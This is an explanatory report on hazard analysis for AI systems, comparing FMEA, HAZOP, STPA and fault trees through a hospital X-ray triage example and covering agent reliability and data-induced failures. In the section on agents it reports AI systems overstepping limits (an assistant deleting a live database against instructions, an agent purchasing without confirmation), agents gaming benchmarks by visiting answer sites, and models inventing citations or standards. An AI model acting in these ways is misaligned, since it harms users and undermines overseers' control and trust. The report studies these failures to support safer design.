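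In step 2, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The radiology department sets the threshold for an urgent flag. The tool ranks the images, and radiologists read them and inform the ward. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback, such as the radiologists' reports. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, its picture of what it controls. The tool's process model includes which images someone has already read.

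**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for "give the image an urgent rank":

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The tool doesn't give an urgent rank when the patient has a collapsed lung |
| Given | The tool gives urgent ranks to many harmless images while a patient with another dangerous condition is waiting |
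| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool gives the urgent rank only when the letter arrives, two hours after the image |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The tool removes the urgent rank when a radiologist opens the image but hasn't read it |

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists five parts of a full entry: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In the last row, the tool is the source and "stopped too soon" is the type. The context is essential because removing the urgent rank is harmless once a radiologist has read the image.

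**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The team works out how each unsafe control action could happen. In one scenario for the last row, a radiologist opens an urgent X-ray, takes a phone call about another patient and closes the image unread. The tool treats an opened image as read, so it removes the urgent rank. The next radiologist sees an ordinary image near the bottom of the list. The tool's process model is wrong because the tool receives no feedback from the system in which radiologists write their reports. The team can derive the safety requirement that the tool must keep the urgent rank until a radiologist signs the report.

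A team doing an FMEA of the queue software would probably miss this scenario, since the software follows its specification. The team could find it with an FMEA of the reading process, if they listed "the radiologist reads the image" as a step and "someone interrupts the radiologist" as a failure mode. The hazards a team finds therefore depend on both the method and the part of the hospital's work they apply it to.

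### Adapting the methods to machine learning

Engineers developed all four methods for systems whose behaviour people specify directly. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its data and training process, so several researchers have extended the methods to cover development as well as the finished product.

Qi and colleagues' version of HAZOP has three levels. The top level covers the whole system in operation. The middle level treats the stages of development, such as data collection and labelling, as nodes, and the bottom level treats layers of the model, or blocks of layers, as nodes. The old guide words have new meanings, so "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. New guide words include "wrong", "invalid" and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). The researchers call a problem on either of the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it can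 hurt someone only through the system level.

They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the top level, they applied the guide word "no" to the flow from the camera to the image classifier. They found that the vehicle could take an erratic path through the water, and proposed a second guidance system based on sound as a remedy. At the middle level, they applied "wrong" to labelling and identified low accuracy as a consequence. Applying "wrong" to labelling would also be useful for the X-ray tool, where someone may have labelled small collapsed lungs as normal.

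The bottom level is less convincing. For a model that extracts features imprecisely, the researchers suggest using deeper layers, which a developer would have to test anyway. Connecting the levels is also difficult. The researchers look for the same or similar guide words on different levels, but concede that this fails when experts describe one problem in different words. They allow a team to stop before the bottom level if it has already found and dealt with every hazard at higher levels, though it is hard to see how a team would know it had found them all.

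DeepSTPA extends STPA in the same two directions. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, first surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation. DeepSTPA therefore adds the developers and the layers of the model to the control structure. The team tried it on a car emergency braking system that learns by trial and error. The analysis produced entries missing from an earlier STPA of emergency braking by other researchers, such as a developer writing an incomplete reward function, the formula that defines which behaviour the system should aim for.

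In the comparison, Qi and colleagues rated ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but with more time and difficulty. This is weak evidence because they rated their own method, in words instead of counts, against an analysis with a narrower scope. Some of the new entries are also not really control actions. For example, a filter window that is too large for the image is a design fault, which ordinary STPA would list as a cause. It is useful to include the people who build the model in the control structure, but ordinary STPA already allows this.

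*From Silos to Systems* reaches a similar conclusion. It applies the standard steps of STPA to a sepsis warning system, an insulin pump and image generators, and records where those steps needed reinterpreting. The resulting guideline is called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Identifying unsafe control actions needed little change, but three adaptations matter for the X-ray tool.

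The first concerns who is in control. The sepsis system, under development in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may be about to fall ill. Officially it only advises them, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the system in effect controls them, and the diagram has to show that. The X-ray tool also in effect controls radiologists if the hospital makes them read strictly in ranked order, because they can no longer move forward an image that worries them.

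PHASE also has analysts draw the system's boundaries around processes such as data collection, because developers can control those but have little control over what a model learns internally. It adds loss scenarios in which the model changes faster than the safeguards around it. For example, if the provider retrains the X-ray tool and the new version detects broken ribs as well, radiologists may start to rely on it for fractures on which nobody has tested it. The PHASE paper includes nine control diagrams, so the method takes work even for small systems.

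Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA by filling in much of the table in advance. Their AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes, from data drift to a breach of the test environment, and gives each one a level, typical causes, detection signals and controls. For drift, the causes include new sensors, the signals include errors on a fixed set of known cases, and the controls include sending doubtful cases down a more cautious route. Including the signals improves FMEA for systems that change after release, because the provider knows what to monitor. The list is generic, so a team using the drift row for a radiology system would still have to find out which hospitals plan to buy new scanners and what the more cautious route would be.

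### Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods

Some safety engineers think that adapting FMEA to AI is a mistake from the start. Khlaaf (2023) makes the best-known version of this case in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits. The argument has four premises:

1. FMEA and fault trees come from hardware safety. Hardware engineers know what each part should do, and can measure how often parts fail at random, for instance when radiation damages a circuit.
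2. Software failures are systematic. If two processes wrongly change the same variable at the same time, the flaw remains until someone changes the design. Treating it as a random failure doesn't lead anyone to the flaw.
3. Because these methods focus on parts, they leave out failures that emerge only from the system as a whole.
4. Machine learning makes all this worse. Models are larger and less predictable than ordinary software, and their designers determine how they learn but not what they learn.

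Khlaaf concludes that such methods cannot measure how dependable an AI system is, let alone uncover new kinds of harm.

The first two premises are a good argument against the numbers in an FMEA, but a weaker one against its rows. A team can list functions, failure modes, effects and causes without knowing any failure rate. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, classify FMEA as a qualitative method, although it also includes numerical scores. In the example row above, the cause is a systematic fault, a model that works at too low a resolution, and the team found it by asking what could go wrong. A fault tree without probabilities still shows which single events would be enough to cause harm.

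A failure rate can be meaningful even though the flaw in the image model is constant. The hospital can count what proportion of its patients have thin rims of air, so the tool has a miss rate. Unlike the failure rate of a light bulb, this rate depends on both the model and the patients, and it could change overnight if the hospital started to receive patients from a different clinic.

The third premise is much harder to answer. Younus and colleagues' review finds that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components, even in mature products. Shefa and Topcu share this view. A fault tree can combine causes, but only those the analyst has thought of.

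An FMEA needs separate functions, but a practitioner interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that functions are spread across a large model without clear boundaries. A team therefore usually has to treat the whole model as one part and describe its failures from the outside.

Khlaaf accepts this limited use of FMEA, for defects in components, provided that it is part of a wider framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system. For complex interactions, the paper recommends STPA. The dispute is therefore over using FMEA as the only method. If the provider of the X-ray tool submitted only an FMEA, it could not answer the objection well, because the FMEA might have no row for an unread image that loses its urgent rank.

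### Evidence from comparisons and case studies

In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. The students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand, apply or use. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it.

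This supports using STPA for software-heavy systems, with some reservations. The experiment measured effectiveness by counting different requirements, so ten trivial ones would count for more than one that prevents a death. The participants were students with detailed instructions, and none of the systems used machine learning. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, led by Leveson, who invented STPA. In that comparison, STPA revealed hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people.

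The most detailed comparison for AI is Rismani and colleagues' study of systems that generate images from text. They held three workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. The lead author did an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours in total, excluding the workshops and interviews.

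| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining model and filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals happen to be equal, so the kinds of problem are more informative. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the system might not understand artists from those groups. The analyst found this subtle, systematic failure with an unmodified FMEA. Only the STPA showed that the ethics team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. It also revealed a missing feedback loop, because the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images.

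One person led both analyses of each stage, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they could check the findings only against published literature because most of the failures had not yet happened. Still, 10 to 12 hours per analysis is a useful figure for planning. That is little time for a medical device provider, although a complete analysis would take longer than these deliberately partial ones.

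Rismani and colleagues' earlier interviews help explain why AI companies have been slow to adopt the methods. Between June and August 2022 they spoke to 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and showed them both FMEA and STPA. The participants liked the structure, and many were already somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, but they noted that an FMEA doesn't prompt the team to consider how people interact with the system. STPA does, but it was less familiar and would need more cooperation between teams. Several wondered how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. This problem hardly affects the X-ray tool, whose intended purpose is narrow, but it does affect the company that supplies its language model.

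These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers. Time ran out before they could comment properly on the last step of STPA. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work.

Two teams may also produce different analyses of the same system. Younus and colleagues identify subjectivity and analyst bias as persistent weaknesses of FMEA, because teams find failure modes by brainstorming. They add that the results become speculative when a technology has no history of failures, which is the normal case for a new AI product. A provider can test consistency with little effort by having two people fill in the same part of the table separately and then compare their entries. A failure mode that only one of them found suggests that there are more to find.

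Some of the methods are also harder to apply late than others. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting the STPA before the FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is usually harder than changing a part. For the X-ray tool, the provider could decide early when an urgent rank should disappear, use HAZOP on each connection to the hospital's systems as it designs them, and fill in the FMEA once it has chosen the models. Fault trees take the most effort per hazard, so they are best kept for the few events that could kill someone.

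### Language models as hazard analysts

These analyses are long and repetitive, so researchers began trying language models on them soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes an early experiment on a simple water heater. The experiment used STPA partly because the method's fixed phrases, such as "stopped too soon", are easy to turn into questions for a model. Two experienced analysts judged the answers.

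*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports how a language model performed on a braking example from the STPA handbook. Of the 50 unsafe control actions the model wrote, people judged 39 (78%) correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. In the framework, an engineer reviews the unsafe control actions before the model writes the scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

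These percentages measure the share of the model's suggestions that were good, not how many hazards it missed. The example also comes from a public handbook that the model may have seen in training. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so one error in ten is probably too high an estimate for today's best ones. But a team building a new product mainly needs to know which hazards are missing from its list, and a better score on this test would not show that.

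Language models seem to help most with working through a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used one with six entries: an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper reports that language models were effective at exploring each possibility systematically, but this was an impression and was not measured in the part of the work on the checklist.

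*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Across models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of that range must come from differences between the systems. But with at most four slots for each control action, an analysis with 183 entries needs at least 46 control actions, so the count also depends on how finely the model has divided up the system. The software ensures that no slot stays empty, but it won't create a slot for the radiologist's phone call if the model leaves that call out of the control structure.

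The same work shows how hard it is to tell whether two analyses agree. The software first compared entries by their identifiers, and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Comparing their wording worked better but still missed many paraphrases. A method that compares meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches among losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Anyone comparing the work of two human teams would face the same difficulty and should match the entries by hand.

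Tetteh and colleagues also describe typical mistakes. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or give a confident verdict without a second opinion. When the researchers gave the model 21 rules for this kind of work, such as not to invent facts and to make requirements measurable, its average safety score on a set of adversarial prompts rose by 79%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

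Model strength mattered too. The researchers had their software analyse its own design, and checked whether the output covered eight principles for governing such tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three. This result is limited evidence, because the software's instructions to the models included the principles and the check was a search for certain phrases.

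Reviewers may miss the most important mistakes in a model's hazard list. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written systems engineering documents with experts' versions. With careful prompting, text analysis software could not tell the two apart, yet the AI-written documents contained serious failures that could be difficult to detect. A fluent table of hazards presents the same danger, although the documents in the study were not hazard analyses. A team that reads the model's list first may spend its time correcting the wording of existing entries. It is safer for the radiologists and engineers to write their own list first, then use the model's list to look for anything they missed.

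## Functional failure

Functional failures, which start in the system itself, come in three kinds:

- In a malfunction, a part departs from its specification. For example, a bug in the X-ray tool's queue software occasionally puts a flagged image in the wrong place.
- In a performance insufficiency, every part works as built but isn't good enough for the job. The image model's low resolution is an example.
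- With a wrong specification, the system does what its developers asked, and the request itself leads to harm. Suppose the specification tells them to flag 95% of all collapsed lungs, and they do. If 100 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs are small and all 50 misses are among them, the tool misses half of the small ones while meeting its target.

Testing a tool against its specification can reveal a malfunction, as well as a performance insufficiency if the specification sets a level of performance. It cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong, because a tool that meets a wrong specification still passes. Finding that error requires asking a radiologist whether the specified target makes sense.

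### How the car standards divide them

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in cars, covers random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and systematic failures, such as a bug (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, Part 1, 2018). The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended.

That assumption does not hold for systems that interpret their surroundings. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, even though nothing has broken. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, a term that covers performance insufficiencies and insufficient specifications. ISO concedes that one could regard these as systematic faults, but they need different measures from those in ISO 26262.

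ISO 21448 also describes how a functional insufficiency leads to harm. Applied to the X-ray tool, the steps are:

1. A triggering condition occurs: a patient arrives with a thin rim of air around the lung.
2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this case the image model's low resolution.
3. The model produces an inadequate output, a score that is too low.
4. That output, alone or together with others, makes the whole system behave hazardously, and the image gets a low rank.
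5. Harm follows if the patient gets worse and nobody steps in.

The triggering condition is the most useful part for a tester. A team that knows the model is wrong about thin rims, and not just that it is sometimes wrong, can collect X-rays with thin rims. The fourth step also matters, because the language model can still raise the rank. ISO's term for a weakness that does damage only in combination with others is "multiple-point functional insufficiency".

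ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. Under it, developers apply adapted clauses of ISO 26262 to an AI system's malfunctions and extended guidance from ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. The document adds a causal model for tracing those insufficiencies to their root causes, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

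UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the model with a specification that leaves a kind of animal out of the training data. The car may then fail to recognise such an animal on the road and hit it. A developer who looked only at the missed detection might just add some pictures of the animal, but tracing the failure back to the specification and correcting it would keep the same gap out of the next dataset. In a hazard log, the primary class would be functional failure, because the data matched the specification.

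ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The same division makes sense for the X-ray tool. The image model's supplier can explain why it scores thin rims too low, but only the provider of the whole tool knows that a low score can leave a patient with a collapsed lung in the waiting area. A supplier that followed ISO/PAS 8800 in full would still not have done the provider's hazard analysis.

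The terms may change. ISO lists the 2024 document as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which will set out definitions and concepts.

### Why systematic failures look random

Like other software failures, most failures of machine learning models are systematic. The image model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one X-ray to the next, so if it scores an image too low once, it will do so every time. The misses look random to the hospital only because which patients arrive is random.

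The difference affects which remedies work. Replacing a worn disk with a new one of the same type can fix the problem, but reinstalling the same model changes nothing. Repeating the examination may not help much either, because a tool that misses a small collapsed lung on one X-ray will probably miss it on another taken the next day.

Language models add some real variation between runs. A setting called temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that outputs can differ even then. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the load on the server. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one is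 picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

### Five ways an output can fail

An output can be missing, wrong, late, overconfident or inconsistent between runs:

| Failure mode | Example in the X-ray tool | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The image model crashes on an unusual file and gives no score | An unranked image, unless the tool puts it at the bottom of the queue by default |
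| Wrong | A thin rim of air gets a low score | Nothing |
| Late | The score arrives 40 minutes after the image | An image that suddenly moves up |
| Overconfident | The tool labels images "99% normal" when 5% of them show a dangerous condition | Nothing, until someone checks many results |
| Inconsistent | The language model rates a letter urgent, then routine when the tool processes it again | A changed rank, if anyone remembers the old one |

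Some functional failures produce no error message. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. It had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 ordinary runs, it was 99% reliable. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it violated the requirement 31 times and never gave a warning.

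A separate monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures, but it checked the same rule that defined a failure, so a high catch rate was likely. The 31% failure rate is not an estimate for real roads, because the difficult runs were designed to expose known weaknesses and the detector was an old one. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and nobody had written a rule against that.

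Checking a system for overconfidence requires testing both its calibration and its discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. If 1% of a set of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a tool that gave every X-ray a 1% chance of showing one would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking them.

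### Language models and agents

Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, so they can also fail through their actions. The X-ray tool would become an agent if the provider let it search patient records, write a short reason for each rank and book further scans.

The written reasons might include **unsupported statements**, such as "sudden chest pain" for a patient whose letter mentions only a cough. Pan and colleagues cite a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained references that didn't exist and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. They count a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning is unsound. They count declining to answer for lack of evidence as a success, so "the letter gives no reason for the X-ray" is a reliable output.

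A provider remains answerable for what its system writes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

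An agent can also **choose the wrong tool**. It might search the archive of old reports when it needs today's letter, and then write a fluent summary of an illness the patient recovered from years ago.

**Actions outside the authorised scope** can cause harm directly. Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The X-ray tool might cancel one patient's scan to make room for another. A written instruction is a weak barrier, so Pan and colleagues recommend technical permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

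Finally, an agent can **game the measured goal** by scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for Rabanser and colleagues' study, reports many cases during testing in which agents went straight to a website that listed the answers. The team blocked such sites and removed the answers from a folder the agents could open. Gaming exposes a wrong specification, since the test rewarded correct answers however the agent obtained them. If the provider rewarded the X-ray tool for shortening the average wait of urgent patients, the tool could succeed by flagging fewer patients as urgent.

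### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Running as agents, the models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. The team also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

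The study has twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The ranges are from the dashboard:

| Group | Measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar use of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
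| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines the two | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

For the first measure, the team averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

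Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore get very different consistency scores. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while another solves every task in three runs out of five. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. The first is much easier to make safe, because a team can identify the 40 tasks it fails and give them to a person. But consistency means little without accuracy. The least accurate agent in the study solved 17% of tasks and still scored 0.80, because it failed so consistently.

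The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. On the dashboard, an agent with 28% accuracy scores 0.76 for reliability and one with 79% scores 0.86. Part of the gap between the two trends comes from how the team built the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most agents already coped so well with failing tools that they had little room to improve in that area.

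The separate measures are more useful to a provider. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. A user who checked only the answers to which that agent gave low confidence would miss many of its mistakes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

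Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their combined safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, has a similar problem. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, scores 0.97, and so does an agent that commits violations of the highest possible severity in 3% of tasks.

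The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and used an older language model, GPT-4o, to judge violations. The researchers suggest that their measures could have given early warning of the Replit and Operator incidents, but they reached this view in hindsight and did not test those products.

The provider of the X-ray tool could still use the method with little effort. It could run the tool five times on each of 1,000 old referral letters and count how many letters change rank. No radiologist would need to label the letters, because the test only compares the tool's outputs with each other.

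### Common-cause failure

A second model that checks the first helps only when the two fail on different cases. ISO 26262 defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements because of a single event or root cause, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. In a cascading failure, by contrast, one element's failure makes another fail.

Suppose the provider adds a second copy of the image model, which misses 10% of collapsed lungs. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the pair would miss 1%. But the copy gives every image the same score as the original, so the pair still misses 10%. What matters is how many of the first model's misses the second model also misses. Here are three possible checks on the image model, with invented figures:

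| Second check | Misses on its own | Misses among the cases the image model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the image model | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| A different model trained on the same X-rays | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| The language model reading the letter | 20% | 50% | 5% |

The language model is the worst of the three on its own and the best safeguard, because it works from different information.

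There is some experimental evidence that the problem affects agents too. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. A provider would still have to measure how much failures overlap in its own system, because this depends on the task and the information each agent receives.

Running one model several times and taking the majority answer has the same weakness. Suppose the language model misreads 20% of letters. If each run has an independent 20% chance of misreading any letter, the majority of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time. If the model always misreads the same 20% of letters, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and all three runs will agree on the mistake. Staff might take that agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

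Yang and Wang consider a simple backup without AI more robust than a second, different model. For the X-ray tool, this backup could be a rule that moves any patient with a low oxygen level to the top of the queue, whatever the models' scores. The rule would also miss many small collapsed lungs, since these often leave the oxygen level normal. But it could catch a patient who is getting worse, while there is still time to act.

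## Data-induced failure

A data-induced failure is caused by training, test or live data that differ from what the design assumes, without any attack on the system. If someone deliberately corrupted the data, the failure counts as adversarial misuse.

Data-induced failures are hard to trace from their effects. Engineers can normally explain why an ordinary system failed by observing it in operation, as Qi and colleagues note, but the cause of a model's failure may lie in how someone collected its training data. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung far down the queue can't tell whether the image model's resolution is too low or a labeller made a mistake two years ago.

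### Gaps, wrong labels and misleading correlations

Suppose the specification requires the X-ray tool to work on both of the hospital's scanners, A and B, but nearly all the training images come from scanner A. The image model has seen few of scanner B's grainier images, so it misses more collapsed lungs in them. Another million images from scanner A would not help. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a dataset without night-time images for a car meant to drive at night.

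Labelling can also introduce errors. To save time, the provider might label old X-rays by searching the radiologists' reports for the words "collapsed lung". The search would also find "no sign of a collapsed lung" and label a healthy patient as ill. Systematic errors like this usually do more damage than the same number of random errors, because the model can learn the pattern. A second labeller won't catch every error, because two radiologists may both overlook a thin rim of air. The provider should therefore compare some labels with CT scans, which show small amounts of trapped air more clearly.

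A model can also learn something useless from correct labels. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest to let the air out. If many training images of collapsed lungs also show a tube, the model may learn to detect the tube instead of the air. It would then do well on patients who are already being treated and badly on untreated patients, who most need to be ranked as urgent.

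In the final draft of its guidance on medical devices, ISO (2026) treats learning from such "non-essential features" as one cause of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work on new data. Comparing the model's performance on training and test data would not reveal the problem if the test images showed the same tubes. The provider would have to measure the detection rate separately for patients without a tube.

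### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when information from the training data also appears in the test data, which makes the test easier than real use. If the provider shuffles all its X-rays and sets aside a fifth for testing, some patients will have images in both sets. The model may recognise a patient's pacemaker or the shape of the ribs and score well without learning much about collapsed lungs.

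ISO's draft defines test data as disjoint from training data, but that definition still allows one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. Assigning each patient to only one set is safer, and testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training images is safer still.

Driving datasets have the same problem when consecutive video frames end up in different sets. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe work by Lilja and colleagues on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets used to train systems that map roads. The training and test recordings included drives through the same places. When the researchers separated the sets by location, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best proved unreliable. Leakage can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong model as well as to overestimate a model's performance.

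### Changes after release

Live data can differ from the training data from the first day, for example when a new hospital installs the tool, or become different over time. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when the hospital replaces a scanner. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes. During a flu epidemic, for example, many more letters mention breathlessness, and a smaller share of those patients have a collapsed lung.

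The two changes need different monitoring. Abbaspour and colleagues list three signals that a provider can track without knowing the correct answers: how much live inputs differ from a reference set, how confident the model is, and whether a separate detector flags an input as unlike the training data. All three may change when a new scanner is introduced. They could easily fail to reveal concept drift, because each letter still looks like the letters in the training data. To detect concept drift, the provider has to compare the ranks with the radiologists' findings, which arrive later and may be wrong if radiologists rely too much on the ranking.

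Systems that look up documents before answering can also fail because those documents are out of date. Suppose the provider gives the language model a store of hospital guidelines on which symptoms are urgent. The hospital revises a guideline, but nobody updates the store. The model applies the old version correctly and so gives the letter the wrong priority. Retraining the model would not fix this. Each document needs a date, an owner and a link to its source, and the provider can test the store with questions whose answers have recently changed.

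A data store can also be incomplete from the start. Babic and colleagues describe a laboratory device that identifies microbes by comparing test results with known profiles. The device accounts for 319 of the 943 safety reports they studied. Most of those 319 reports concern misidentified microbes, and many of the errors appear to stem from limits in the device's knowledge base. The device is not a language model, but it depends on its reference data in the same way.

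### How an average hides a hazard

The X-ray tool flags 95% of collapsed lungs overall. Suppose the provider now separates the results by scanner:

| Scanner | Collapsed lungs a year | Share flagged | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 97% | 873 | 27 |
| B | 100 | 77% | 77 | 23 |
| Both | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |

The tool misses 23% of patients with a collapsed lung on scanner B, nearly eight times the 3% it misses on scanner A. Scanner B images only a tenth of these patients but accounts for almost half of the misses. The tool still detects 95% of cases across both scanners, so it would pass if the provider's target was 95% overall.

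The average also depends on how many patients go to each scanner. If b is the share of collapsed lungs imaged on scanner B, and the two detection rates stay the same, then:

missed patients a year = 1,000 × [0.03 × (1 − b) + 0.23 × b] = 30 + 200b

When b is 10%, the tool misses 50 patients. If scanner A breaks down and half of the patients move to scanner B, the tool misses 130, even though the software and each scanner's images are unchanged.

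Finding such a gap takes more data than a team might expect. Only one X-ray in a thousand shows a collapsed lung and comes from scanner B, so a random test set would need 100,000 X-rays, a full year of the hospital's images, to include 100 such cases. The provider should collect these cases deliberately and weight the results by each group's true share of patients when it calculates the overall rate.

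The provider can't do this for every combination of scanner, age, sex and illness, because the groups soon become tiny. If it divided the 100 cases by sex and into four age bands, each group would hold about 12 patients. The hazard analysis can help by identifying the groups where there is a plausible reason to expect worse performance or more severe harm.

There is little published evidence on how AI medical devices perform in different patient subgroups. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of 43 AI devices that manufacturers had recalled in the United States had reported clinical studies. Only one of those studies gave results by sex, and two gave them by age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported bias assessment for 631 devices, or 91% of its sample. Manufacturers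 may have done such assessments without publishing them, but a hospital buying a device can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

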